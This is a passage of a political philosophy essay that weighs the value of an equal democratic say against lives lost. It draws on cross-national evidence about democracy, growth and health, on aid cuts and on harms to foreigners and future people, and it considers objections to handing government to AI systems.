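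Christiansen, in *Voter incompetence and the legitimacy of representative democracy*, grants that legitimacy requires competence and that voters lack it, but denies that this makes representative democracy illegitimate. Elections are only one part of making policy, and he thinks voters' incompetence does not taint the rest of the process enough to make the system illegitimate. Landa and Pevnick (2019), in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, go further and treat representative government as a defensible way of delegating decisions to particularly competent citizens. These replies work well for technical policies that few voters think about, but less well for drug laws if Halstead is right that public opinion keeps those laws in place.

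Someone who accepts High Stakes Instrumentalism can reject Brennan's conclusion without arguing about results, although Halstead says otherwise. If a sentencing commission and a voting exam would both prevent severe injustice, someone who values citizens' equal standing can choose the commission because it does not rank citizens.

### Correcting mistakes

Another reply to both arguments is that democracies can correct their mistakes. An article in Public Seminar (2017) concludes that improving liberal democracy is the only sensible and legitimate solution to its problems. Halstead's own test supports this reply, because people can change a bad policy by persuading one another if policy follows opinion.

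The American record of correcting such errors is mixed. According to The Sentencing Project's *Mass Incarceration Trends* (2026), the United States held about 360,000 people in prisons and jails in the early 1970s and holds nearly two million now. States have begun to try changes to sentencing and drug policy, and federal reforms have reduced some excessive sentences, but many policymakers want to reverse these reforms. If the number of drug prisoners fell steadily from 560,000 to 362,000 between 2010 and 2026, they spent over 7 million years in custody in total during that decline. Public opinion on the wars turned too late. Halstead cites a 2014 Gallup report that more Americans had come to see the war in Afghanistan as a mistake, but most of the deaths he counts had already happened by then.

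Voters' ability to correct errors does shorten them, though, and any alternative to democracy has to do as well overall. Suppose a democracy makes ten severe errors in a century and takes ten years to correct each, while an AI government makes two that last 60 years each because nobody can vote it out. Counting overlapping errors separately, people live under severe injustice for 100 years under the democracy and 120 under the AI government. An AI system whose powers the legislature could take back might do better than either.

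How well democracies correct their errors also depends on who can vote. Malcolm argues in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that governments must take account of the interests of everyone with a vote or risk losing power. The Sentencing Project reports that millions of Americans cannot vote because of felony convictions, so some of the people most harmed by drug laws cannot vote against the politicians who support those laws. Restoring their right to vote would be a democratic remedy. They are probably too few to outnumber the supporters of harsh drug laws nationally, but they could decide close elections in the states, which hold more drug prisoners than the federal government does.

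## Costs that fall on foreigners, future people and others without a vote

Americans who lose their vote after a felony conviction could get it back, but many of the people harmed by a rich democracy's decisions live abroad or are not yet born. So far the invented country's citizens have borne all the risks of their decisions, so each could ask whether having a say was worth the risk to her. A foreigner who dies because of the same vote had no say to compensate for the risk.

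Defenders of equal say mostly treat it as something fellow citizens owe one another. On Singer's account, for example, a citizen on the losing side should accept the result because she was party to a fair compromise. Since foreigners were not party to that compromise, equal say may justify citizens in accepting harm from their own mistakes, but not in imposing that harm on people who had no part in the decision.

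Taken strictly, this argument would forbid almost every policy, since even a change in farm subsidies leaves some foreigner worse off. On a weaker, more plausible version, people may make others slightly worse off for their own benefit, as drivers do, and having a say is one such benefit. If it is worth nine hours of life a year to each citizen, then citizens may harm outsiders for its sake only as much as they may for any other benefit of that size, which is not very much. Democracy would then justify far less harm through arms exports, which mostly kill people abroad, than through speed limits.

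### Half the deaths abroad

Suppose the gap in outcomes is the same size as before, but half the avoidable deaths are in a neighbouring country, because voters refuse to clean up pollution that crosses the border. The table gives the lowest yearly value of a citizen's say at which the country of 50 million should still keep democracy.

| Deaths averted each year, half of them abroad | Deaths abroad count for nothing | They count a tenth as much | They count equally |
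|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 5,000 | 13 hours | 14 hours | 26 hours |
| 100,000 | 11 days | 12 days | 22 days |

Ignoring foreigners altogether only halves the figures, so favouring citizens makes less difference here than one might expect. It would matter far more if nearly all the deaths were abroad.

All three columns compare the total value of citizens' say with the total loss of life, and the non-voter argument is an objection to that comparison. Suppose a say is worth 20 hours a year, pollution policy accounts for a twentieth of it, and the neighbouring country has 5 million people. At 2,500 deaths a year, each neighbour loses about five and a half days of life a year so that ten citizens can each keep an hour's worth of say. The loss is greater than the gain, so weighing the totals is enough to rule this out. But if weighing were the only test, citizens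 could keep control of pollution policy at up to 190 deaths a year, which would take about ten hours of life a year from each neighbour. The neighbours could still complain that they get nothing in return, so the limit should be lower than 190.

The country could hand pollution policy to an AI system and keep everything else. Citizens' say over the rest would be worth about 3,600 deaths a year, more than the 2,500 deaths at home. But the system would help the neighbours only if the people who set it up told it to count foreigners. A system designed to serve only citizens might recommend sending more pollution across the border, and its results would look excellent to anyone who counted only citizens' lives.

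### Equal stakes in a common world

Christiano uses the idea of a "common world" to explain why democracy belongs to some groups and not others. In a common world, nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Its members have roughly equal stakes in how it develops, so it is just to give them an equal say in running it. Christiano thinks that modern states often create common worlds, because so much depends on their laws, courts and schools, and that in many societies 80 to 90 per cent of the population shares one. People can share a common world without sharing a culture.

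Children and long-term foreign residents also live in this common world, but most of them cannot vote. A child will vote later, so over her whole life she may have as much say as her parents, unless she dies early because of their decisions. A foreign resident may never have a say. Her stakes are much like a citizen's, so the simplest remedy is to let her vote.

In *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In*, Holder (2011) objects that states have often tied people's interests together by force. Canada brought the Saanich First Nations of British Columbia under its laws, and Holder, a settler, doubts that her interest in how the Saanich use their land entitles her to a say in it. If she is right, giving the Saanich equal votes in Canada does not make it fair for them to bear the costs of Canadian decisions. Christiano agrees that the Saanich suffered an injustice and suggests remedying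 it with partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation.

Holder also argues that outsiders should respect a democracy's choices because refusing treats its people as less capable of deciding than other peoples. Canadians recognised Barack Obama as president for this reason, even if they thought John McCain would govern better. By the same reasoning, she thinks her duty to obey Canada's decisions ends when they fail to respect people in other societies as equals. This limit depends on how a policy treats outsiders, not on how many it kills. A war of conquest clearly crosses it, but pollution that kills 2,500 foreigners without interfering in their government might not, so the limit can only be part of the answer.

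She suggests that if people lived in entirely separate common worlds, Christiano's principle would give them little reason to include one another in decisions. Christiano strongly disagrees, since people can have some interests in common without sharing nearly all of them. He thinks Canadians, Mexicans and Europeans ought to have some say in what happens in the United States, for now through negotiation between states. Negotiation works only if governments represent their people and nobody takes unfair advantage. Many governments do not represent their people, and a poor country usually has little to offer in exchange for cleaner air. But Christiano warns against undermining the limited justice that states have achieved for the sake of a speculative gain to the world. His warning is a reason for caution about handing foreign policy to an AI system.

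### A vote for everyone affected

A more radical answer is to give outsiders a say. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024) illustrate it in *The All-Affected Principle* with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some places get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but only American law applies to him.

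Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) is the best-known defence of giving a vote to everyone a decision affects. As Fung and Gray summarise it, everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them, because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until voters have made it. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin argues that living near one another was only ever a stand-in for how often, how deeply, how widely and how certainly people interact. Trade and war now connect people who live far apart, and states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for crimes such as counterfeiting the state's currency. He thinks distant people who are regularly and deeply affected should have a vote, perhaps only on the kinds of law that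 affect them.

The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose version of the all-affected principle is the usual starting point, saw difficulties in giving a say to everyone a decision affects. School policy and zoning affect different residents of the same city, so each decision might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. Dahl also quoted a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Fung and Gray suggest that some of these supposedly absurd results may be advantages in a world of cross-border problems.

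It is less clear that a vote would protect the people who need it. In the pollution example, 50 million citizens who do not want to pay for cleaner air would outvote 5 million neighbours ten to one. The neighbours would do better if votes were proportional to stakes, one of the schemes that Angell and Huseby discuss in *The All Affected Principle*. But to set the weights, somebody must first decide how a risk of death compares with a higher electricity bill, which is much of what the vote was about. Votes would also no longer be equal, so the principle would replace equal say instead of extending it.

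Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that there should be limits on what people may vote about, even in an ideal world where democracy could include everybody. Such limits seem the more promising protection for foreigners. A less demanding protection is to require decision-makers to review the effects on outsiders, which Fung and Gray count as a weak form of influence. An AI system could estimate the deaths abroad from every bill without taking away any citizen's vote, though voters could ignore the estimate.

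### Favouring one's own members

Many people think a state may do more for its members than for others, as parents may for their children. Few think it may therefore harm others without limit. A parent may pay for her own child's piano lessons and not a stranger's, but she may not take the stranger's medicine. Halstead argues that even under strongly nationalist theories, states have no right to impose massive costs on other countries, and that many theories that fall short of full equality still require rich countries to help distant people who do not have enough.

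Immigration is a harder case. Border controls threaten people with sanctions under laws they had no part in making, and Halstead cites economists who estimate that open borders would double the world's output. He says a state's duties to its citizens could justify today's controls only if the state valued foreigners' welfare at close to zero. Nobody can be confident in that estimate of output, because it assumes far more migration than has ever been recorded, and the philosopher David Miller denies that border controls are coercive. Citizens also have a special interest in this decision because admitting people now affects who will vote later, but that is a stronger reason to control who becomes a citizen than to refuse temporary work permits.

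### The cuts to American aid

In 2025 the United States closed its Agency for International Development (USAID), the world's largest government aid agency. *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025), published in The Lancet, tries to estimate how many people would die as a result. It uses data on 133 poor and middle-income countries from 2001 to 2021 and adjusts for lasting differences between countries and factors such as income, sanitation and health spending. Compared with funding below $2 a person per year, funding of at least $7.10 was associated with a 15 per cent lower age-adjusted death rate and 32 per cent lower mortality among children under five. Funding had no significant link with deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect.

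They then compared two futures, one in which funding stayed at its 2023 level and one in which 83 per cent of it disappeared in 2025 and the rest from 2026. In the second, 14 million more people would die by 2030 (uncertainty range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including about 4.5 million children under five.

The College Fix's *NYU professor challenges patently absurd claim USAID cuts will kill 14 million* quotes Aaron Brown's objection that the study behind the estimate credits USAID with the entire fall in world mortality since 2001 and with saving another 13 million lives. Reason (2026) compares the study with a later paper by the same research group, which links high levels of aid from all donors to a 23 per cent fall in mortality. USAID provided about a sixth of that aid, yet the two papers together imply that it produced about two-thirds of the effect. This criticism is strong because countries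 that received a lot from USAID probably received a lot from other donors too, and the study's main model does not adjust for that.

*I tried reproducing that Lancet study about USAID cuts* reran a simpler version of the study's analysis, without the control variables. Higher spending still went with fewer deaths at first, but the link lost statistical significance after ranking countries' funding year by year or using a different statistical model. A commenter replied that dropping the controls makes a real effect harder to detect, so this is weak evidence against the study.

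The forecast also assumed that funding would end completely, but the magazine Asterisk reported that the government had restored some of it after an outcry. The later paper projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if all donors' cuts follow current trends and 22.6 million if the cuts are severe, according to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*. The Impact Counter, another model, put the deaths from the American cuts at 332,553 by 26 June 2025, according to the University of Maryland School of Medicine's *BU researcher warns of 367,000 deaths from halted USAID programs*. At that pace the first year's total would be less than half of the Lancet study's 1.8 million, but the model covers only 42 per cent of the agency's former budget. All these figures are projections, not counts of people known to have died.

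Even if the study greatly overestimates the deaths, the cuts would be hard to defend by appeal to equal say. Suppose again that a citizen's whole say is worth nine hours of life a year, and that aid accounts for a hundredth of it. Across 340 million Americans, their say over aid is worth 3,400 life-years a year, or about 113 deaths if each death costs 30 years of life. The study projects about 2.4 million deaths a year from 2026. If that figure were 100 times too high, there would still be 24,000 deaths a year. Even if foreigners' lives also counted only a tenth as much, those deaths would outweigh Americans' say over aid about twenty times over.

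A defender of the cuts can answer that Americans were only declining to give, not placing a burden on anyone. WBHM's *Study* attributes to one of the Lancet study's authors the figure that the average taxpayer contributed about 18 cents a day, but people may refuse to give even small amounts. Whether the defense succeeds depends on whether Americans owed the aid. If they did, they could not cancel the debt by voting, any more than a couple can cancel a loan by agreeing not to repay it. If they did not, they were free to stop, though probably not overnight, because patients had come to depend on the medicine. Giving Americans an equal say settles who among them decides about aid, but not what they owe to others.

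It is also doubtful how far the cuts were a democratic decision. Congress had approved the money, but President Trump suspended most aid by executive order on his first day back in office, and within two months his administration announced that it would cancel 83 per cent of USAID's programmes. In July 2025 Congress voted to withdraw about $8 billion of foreign aid, endorsing part of the change after the fact. A defender of democracy could reasonably blame the president for acting before Congress did, and say that the case supports stronger legislatures.

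But Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium also announced aid cuts of between 25 and 40 per cent. Halstead cites polling from 2015 in which most voters in rich democracies wanted less aid. They may have wanted this partly because they overestimated aid spending, since 26 per cent of Britons thought aid was among the two or three largest items of public spending, when it made up 1.1 per cent. Telling voters the true figure might change some minds without reducing their say.

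### People not yet born

Future people cannot vote, negotiate or protest. Comparing gains and losses within each citizen's life helped to defend democracy when risks fell evenly, but it fails when the risks fall on people not yet born. If voters reject a policy that would prevent 100,000 deaths a year starting a century from now, almost none of them run any risk themselves, so the comparison would justify keeping their say however much their descendants were harmed.

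*Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by Tyler John and William MacAskill, proposes remedies that include government research on the long-term future, assessments of how policies will affect future people, citizens' assemblies that consider their interests, and a legislative chamber devoted to them. The first three could leave today's voters in charge, but a chamber with a veto could block those voters' decisions.

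The obvious objection is that such a chamber would overrule living voters on behalf of people who can neither challenge its decisions nor dismiss it. Supporters of lower public debt and supporters of more public investment would both claim to be defending future people. Giving future people votes in proportion to their number would not work either. The invented country has 625,000 births a year, so 625 million people will be born there in the next thousand years, over twelve times its present population. Their delegates would win every vote, and counting people even further into the future would lead towards the fanaticism about vast futures discussed earlier.

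Yet future people cannot object to what present voters do to them either. Courts and trustees already act for infants, who cannot instruct them, and do so tolerably well when the infant's interest is clear. A chamber representing future people could likewise consider only harms that are clear on almost any view of their interests. Its only power could be to send bills back, so the legislature could still pass them but would have to do so openly.

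Climate policy is the clearest candidate for such a cost. Halstead says many democracies failed to meet even the limited demands of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, and cites an estimate of more than a 1 per cent risk of warming above 6°C. That risk now looks smaller because climate scientists have since narrowed their estimates of how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, but the expected harm remains large. The non-voter argument also applies more strongly to emissions than to withholding aid, because emitting is more clearly a way of harming people.

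Much of the harm from greenhouse gas emissions falls on foreigners and later generations, and any one country's emissions cause only part of it. Voters who refuse to cut their country's emissions may be reluctant to pay while other countries do not, and dictatorships have the same incentive. An AI system that governed one country could at best remove that country's share of the harm, so democracy there worsens outcomes by less than the total damage suggests. Citizens still owe something for their own share, and the people who will live with the damage never agreed to excuse them.

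## What cross-national data say about outcomes under democracy and its rivals

Democracies' failures towards foreigners and future people do not show that a rival system would do better. Researchers have tested this more directly by comparing outcomes in democracies with those in autocracies, where citizens cannot vote their rulers out. Most have found that democracies do better or that the difference is too small to measure, although a recent analysis of growth since 2001 is an exception.

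### Economic growth

Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They mostly counted a country as democratic if Freedom House, a research group, rated it free or partly free and Polity IV, an academic dataset, gave it a positive score. On this measure, countries became democratic 122 times and stopped being democratic 71 times. For example, Argentina became democratic in 1973, stopped being democratic with the coup of 1976 and became democratic again in 1983.

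The main difficulty in estimating democracy's effect on income is that countries tend to democratise just after their GDP per capita has fallen. A simple comparison could mistake the slump for an effect of democracy, or credit democracy with the recovery. Acemoglu and colleagues first adjusted for each country's recent GDP and permanent characteristics, and estimated that 25 years after a lasting democratisation, a country is about 20 per cent richer than it would otherwise have been. Comparing new democracies with autocracies that had similar recent GDP gave 20 to 25 per cent. Because democracy spreads in regional waves, they also predicted each country's regime from what happened in its region, which gave about 25 per cent. The regional method best protects against hidden causes within a country, but it could mislead if whatever spread democracy through a region also helped its economies.

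Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2024), in *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, estimated the effect of democracy on growth separately for each country between 1959 and 2018. They found that becoming a liberal democracy raises annual growth by about half a percentage point in the long run, which would make a country about 16 per cent richer after 30 years than it would otherwise be. Most of the benefit seems to come from freedom of expression, freedom of association and a legislature that can restrain the executive. Clean elections have a smaller effect. A government without elections could in principle allow free speech, so part of the economic benefit might survive if citizens lost the vote, and with it their equal say.

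Tudor's *What Democracy Does … And Does Not Do* (2025) counts fifteen peer-reviewed global studies of economic growth from the previous decade. Thirteen found clear positive effects of democracy, and the other two found positive effects that were indirect or depended on strong existing institutions.

In the preprint *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, Narita (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for 2001 to 2019. He estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, reduced growth by 2.2 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, that would leave a country about a third poorer than it would otherwise have been. Narita blames populism and protectionism, which discouraged trade and investment. He also finds that democracy reduced income inequality and slowed the growth of carbon emissions, so democracies may have given up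 some growth in exchange for these outcomes.

If this is right, citizens of democracies are already giving up a lot of growth in exchange for their say in government. But the estimate is hard to believe. The United States and China are three standard deviations apart on Narita's measure, which implies a difference in growth of 6.6 percentage points a year. The actual difference was about seven points, so China's having started much poorer would explain almost none of it.

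Narita's method also depends on historical factors, such as the death rates of European settlers, that supposedly affect recent growth only through democracy. Another factor is whether a country mines copper or produces certain crops, but China's boom raised the price of copper, which presumably helped copper producers whatever their form of government. He gets similar results from five sets of such factors and from methods that allow some of them to be invalid. This agreement is reassuring if the factors' flaws are unrelated, but much less so if they all pick out poor former colonies that were due to catch up with richer countries.

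### Health and famine

The evidence on health bears more directly on how many deaths an equal say in government can justify. Bollyky, Templin and colleagues (2019), in *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality*, compared 15 countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 with 55 that stayed autocratic. They compared each new democracy with an average of autocracies, weighted to match its income, schooling, urbanisation and child mortality. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15 was 3 per cent higher in the new democracies than in the matched averages. This estimate excludes the effects of HIV because foreign donors had paid for much of its treatment in both democracies and autocracies.

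In the invented country of 50 million, a person of 15 has about 65 years left, so a gain of 3 per cent is about two years. Since 625,000 people reach that age each year, the total annual gain is about 1.2 million life-years, or 40,000 deaths averted. That is eight times the 5,000-death gap in the middle version of the example, but in democracy's favour. A country where people already live to 80 would probably gain less, because most of the 15 countries had more room to improve.

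Bollyky and colleagues also examined deaths by cause, using a measure of each country's accumulated democratic experience. The average country's increase in democratic experience over 20 years was associated with a fall of nearly 10 per cent in deaths from cardiovascular disease. When they removed free and fair elections from the measure, the link with deaths from injuries and non-communicable diseases disappeared. Elections therefore seem to matter more for health than for growth, perhaps because voters can punish a government that neglects its hospitals.

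Autocracies in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each raised life expectancy by at least ten years between 1996 and 2016, though they received a lot of foreign aid and Rwanda started just after a genocide. At least four earlier studies found no clear link between democracy and infant or child mortality. Tudor reports that most studies find a link, but that democracies have no advantage in preventing child malnutrition or in immunisation coverage.

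The evidence for Sen's claim that functioning democracies do not have famines is also mixed. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people under a government that punished officials for reporting bad harvests, while India had no comparable famine after independence. Critics have cited Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments, as counterexamples. Whether they are depends on how many deaths make a famine and how democratic the governments were. Wealth also explains part of the pattern, since a rich country would probably avoid famine under almost any government. Poor democracies are therefore the best test of Sen's claim, and India's record supports it.

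But democracy did not protect Indians as well from ordinary hunger and disease. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Jean Drèze and Sen compared India's annual death rate of 12 per thousand with China's of 7. The difference meant nearly 4 million extra deaths a year in India, and over eight years it killed more people than the Chinese famine. Each person's extra risk of dying was 1 in 200 a year, more than twice the risk in the largest version of the invented example. This would be the clearest historical case of more people dying because their country was a democracy, except that abolishing elections was not the only way to save them. The Indian state of Kerala also held elections, and its people lived about as long as the Chinese did.

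### The pandemic

Autocracies seemed at first to be better at saving lives during Covid. Narita estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy caused 22.4 more excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) per 100,000 people between 2020 and 2022, mainly because democracies began with weaker and narrower restrictions. That is about 11,000 deaths in a country of 50 million. Even if the country lost that many people in each of three pandemic years, and had such a pandemic every 30 years, it would average about 1,100 deaths a year. That is still below 1,667 a year, the most that democracy could justify if each person's say is worth nine hours a year.

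Autocracies may not have this advantage, however. Tudor says that research covering longer periods has found no consistent benefit of autocracy. China reported 8.5 covid deaths per 100,000 people, but a mid-range independent estimate is 185. That is about the same as in Taiwan and South Korea and three times Japan's 60, and all three democracies avoided China's prolonged lockdowns. China held deaths down for almost three years, but about 1.4 million people died in the three months after it relaxed its rules, so a comparison that stopped in 2021 would have made its record look much better.

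### How far to trust the numbers

False reporting is a wider problem. Tudor cites an estimate, based on satellite images of lights at night, that dictatorships overstate their yearly growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Narita also finds that democracy had a negative effect on the growth of night lights between 2001 and 2013, so his result does not rest on official figures alone. Health statistics are harder to check with satellite images.

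Estimates of democracy's effect on growth also depend on the democracy index used. Some indices count a country as a democracy only after a government has lost an election and left office. Knutsen and Wig (2015) point out that governments rarely lose elections when the economy is growing fast, so these indices can label successful young democracies as dictatorships and understate democracy's effect on growth. For example, Tudor calls Botswana Africa's fastest-growing economy since the middle of the twentieth century, and its ruling party did not lose a national election until 2024.

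A more basic limit is that there are fewer than 200 countries, and most rarely change regime. In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) tested how large democracy's effect on GDP must be for researchers to detect it reliably. He paired the GDP history of one real country with the political history of another, which removed any true relationship between them. He then added an effect of known size and checked how often a standard method found it. The method found it at least 80 per cent of the time only if democracy made countries about 16 per cent richer. When he ran 2,400 versions of the usual analysis on the real data, the average estimate was 9 per cent, below that threshold.

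If the true effect is small, the estimates that reach statistical significance may be far too large or even have the wrong sign. Journals make this worse if they prefer significant results. Doucette cites a review by Gerring, Knutsen and Berge that found evidence of selection for significant results among more than 1,100 analyses of democracy's effects, most of which reported a positive relationship or none. Acemoglu and colleagues adjust for past GDP more carefully than Doucette's standard method does, so his test does not refute their result. But it is a good reason to trust the direction of that result more than its size.

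Because of these limits, comparisons between countries could hardly detect a gap of 5,000 deaths a year in the invented country, which is under 1 per cent of all deaths there. They make it unlikely that autocracy generally saves 100,000 lives a year in a country of that size, but they cannot show whether keeping democracy causes 5,000 deaths a year or prevents them.

### The best autocracies

Most of these studies compare democracy with the average autocracy instead of with democracy's best rival. Tudor notes that in every decade since the 1960s, autocracies have been overrepresented among both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing economies. An admirer of Singapore could therefore accept the averages and still think that a well-run autocracy produces better outcomes than democracy.

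But a country that gives up elections cannot ensure that it will get a government like Singapore's. Suppose it had a one-in-four chance of a government that would avert 5,000 deaths a year and a three-in-four chance of one that would cause 2,000 more. On average, deaths would rise by 250 a year, and citizens could not vote out a bad government. The better government would be a feasible alternative only if the country had a reliable way of getting it.

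Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, explains why a reliable way is hard to find. He defends democracy because it disperses power, without assuming that voters are wise. He mainly criticises the political theorist Daniel A. Bell's proposal to choose a country's top leaders by merit instead of by election. Political merit is vague, so top leaders can promote their allies and call it merit. Bagg thinks Xi Jinping used his anti-corruption campaign this way before China abolished presidential term limits in 2018. Elected leaders also try to entrench themselves, but they know their opponents may win and retaliate, and organised opposition parties can resist them.

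Bagg makes a similar case against Brennan's proposal to restrict the vote. A party with a small, temporary majority could set an educational requirement that excluded its opponents' supporters. The remaining voters would reelect the party, which could then set a stricter requirement. Ordinary gerrymandering has limits because the districts must still contain all the voters, but excluding voters could keep shrinking the electorate.

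Bagg allows that undemocratic governments may sometimes govern better, but denies that their advantage is systematic or large enough to justify the greater risk of tyranny. This is a strong argument against the human rivals democracy has had, and it explains the data well. But it depends on the rival's advantage being modest. Bagg sets intrinsic value aside and acknowledges that many people would understandably give up equal votes for dramatic improvements.

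### A price seldom paid

Citizens of democracies have mostly not had to accept worse outcomes to keep elections, because the alternatives have been, on average, no better and often much worse. Their loyalty to democracy is therefore little evidence of how many lives they think an equal say is worth. The philosophers who defend democracy's intrinsic value have formed their judgments in the same conditions. Their confidence that democracy is worth the sacrifices it requires may partly reflect how small those sacrifices have been.

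The record still gives some reason to doubt promises that a rival to democracy will produce much better outcomes, because many autocrats have made them and few have delivered. But autocrats usually failed for reasons such as entrenching their power, hiding bad news and neglecting people who could not remove them. An AI system might share those faults if its owners had them, or it might fail in ways no dictator has. No country in these datasets had a system that voters could overrule and that had predicted the results of policy better than they did for 20 years. How far to believe such a system would depend on its own record of advice, which growth rates under past autocracies and democracies do not measure.

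## Whether doubt about AI advice does the work credited to democratic value

Someone who refuses to let an AI system govern may claim that an equal say justifies worse outcomes when she doubts that outcomes would be worse. She may not believe, for example, that the system would prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Her refusal would then not be evidence of how much an equal say is worth.

We can test for this by supposing she knew that the system was right about what saves lives, that it had no aims of its own, that no company or minister could steer it, and that the country could switch it off. If she would then accept its rule, she refused because of doubt, and she values each citizen's say at less than 26 hours of life a year, the figure at which equal say balances a gap of 5,000 deaths. If she would still refuse, she seems to value something about democracy at least that much.

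The test has limits. People find it hard to believe a stipulation fully, just as someone who accepts for the sake of argument that a stranger's pill is harmless may still not want to swallow it. Those who still refuse AI government under the test may therefore do so partly out of doubt. And someone who would accept a perfect AI government may still care about equal say, though not enough to let 5,000 people die for it each year.

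A recent exchange gives some support to the suspicion that doubt about AI, rather than the intrinsic value of democracy, explains why people object to handing decisions to AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, and so assumes that the doubts have been resolved. Most of the critical comments on the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that published the post, question whether such conditions would hold. Readers asked how anyone could verify an AI system's moral judgment, and what would stop a state or company from seizing control of it. One thought that in a large country, where a single vote has almost no effect, democracy is mainly valuable because it governs better. Bentham's Bulldog replied that his claim was conditional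 on guarantees. Few commenters said that people should keep power even if the guarantees held, though comments on one post are weak evidence of what most people think.

Some doubts are hard to remove without also removing what matters to defenders of an equal say. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers proposals to let experts choose the values of AI systems. If we assume the results would be good, that answers the complaint that the experts' choices would deepen inequality, but not the complaint that the experts would be imposing values on people or dominating them.

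### Collective moral achievement

Donahue in effect tests whether the case for democracy depends on doubt about AI advice, because his definition of AI epistocracy settles the question of competence. He thinks the Collective Moral Achievement Objection survives. It holds that no form of epistocracy gives a people adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means the people as a whole, since individuals could still be brave or generous under an AI government.

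Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 is a plausible example of such an achievement. But only a small minority of British people could vote then, and hundreds of thousands of others had taken part by signing petitions. The example suggests that a people needs a government it can influence, but not necessarily one in which everybody has an equal say. Donahue could reply that an AI government that always did the right thing would leave people nothing to petition for.

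That reply draws attention to the people who suffer in the meantime. A people can earn credit for ending an injustice only if it could have let the injustice continue, and Britain had let this one continue for well over a century. Parents let children make mistakes so that they learn, but not mistakes that kill the neighbours. If 5,000 people die each year so that the rest can have the chance to do right unaided, those who die have a strong complaint. A people that gave up power to save them might count that as a moral achievement, though perhaps it would have no chance at another.

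The objection is more persuasive against handing over every decision than against handing over only road safety, which would leave a people many other chances to act well or badly. It may also be a good reason to prefer advice to rule, since voters who accept a recommendation that requires sacrifice have still chosen to make that sacrifice.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers a system that would capture citizens' preferences better than voting does, modelled on Multivac, the computer in Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* that determines an election's result by questioning one voter. The paper argues that citizens would lose equal control over the state and the ability to contest its decisions, and that nobody could hold a language model accountable, because it has no moral responsibility for its output. An essay in Engelsberg Ideas, *The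 classical key to the AI revolution*, adds that even if a system identified citizens' judgments correctly, nothing would ensure that they had formed them through informed debate with one another.

Accountability would keep part of its value under an AI system that made no mistakes. There would be no mistakes to deter or correct, but if citizens are also entitled to an answer from someone who could have decided otherwise, they would still lose that. However, most people who recoil from the idea of an AI government are probably thinking that it would go wrong, rather than about their country's moral record or who owes them an answer.

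### Being right and being entitled to rule

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, takes a position between doubting the expert and valuing equal say for its own sake. He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but argues that an expert who is right may still lack the standing to rule people who can reasonably deny that she is an expert. Even if the pope has a pipeline to God's will, Estlund says, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

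If every refusal counted, one unreasonable person could veto any government. Estlund therefore distinguishes qualified from disqualified points of view, and allows that a qualified view can be mistaken. People who believe that their race has a right to rule others hold a disqualified view. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he suggests that the same might be true of someone who rejects a government because it does not make him king or because it gives too much power to the fairies.

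Estlund thinks a procedure must tend to reach good decisions as well as be generally acceptable. Flipping a coin is fair and easy, but nobody would accept laws made that way. On his view, democracy need only do better than chance and better than the other generally acceptable procedures. Its decisions then bind people, within limits, even when the decisions are wrong, as a jury's verdict binds a jailer who thinks the prisoner is innocent.

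This gives the test two versions. In the first, the AI system is always right but reasonable people can still doubt it. Estlund's objection still holds here, because on his account a person's doubt can give her a valid complaint even when the doubt is mistaken. In the second, the system's superiority is so evident that no qualified view denies it, and the objection no longer applies.

Mulligan replies that this requirement would also rule out democracy and every other plausible form of government, since some reasonable person objects to each. A democrat might answer that epistocracy, unlike democracy, has to rank some citizens above others, and that reasonable people dispute such rankings, which Estlund calls invidious comparisons. But this answer is weaker against an AI system, because people can accept that the system is wiser than all of us without accepting that their neighbours are wiser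 than they are. People could still reasonably dispute whether the system is wise at all.

Estlund also discusses Aristotle's argument against rule by a wise few, which is that they would decide better if they consulted others. Aristotle made an exception for anyone so much wiser than everyone else that consulting others would not help, and he thought such a person should rule. There has probably never been such a person in human politics. An AI system might fit the description, at least for questions such as which vaccination schedule prevents the most deaths.

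Two other replies to epistocracy don't depend on what people can reasonably accept. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that a government's options may depend on how it decides. People might comply with a vaccination law they had voted for and resist the same law from an AI system, so the better decision-maker could have worse options. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority can be justified only as a remedy for the subject's own unreliability. This justification fails if she is about as unreliable when she follows a policy of obeying the expert. Voters who are bad at judging vaccines may be just as bad at judging which AI system to trust. That is a serious problem when the systems are new, but judging a record is often easier than doing the work, as when a patient chooses a surgeon.

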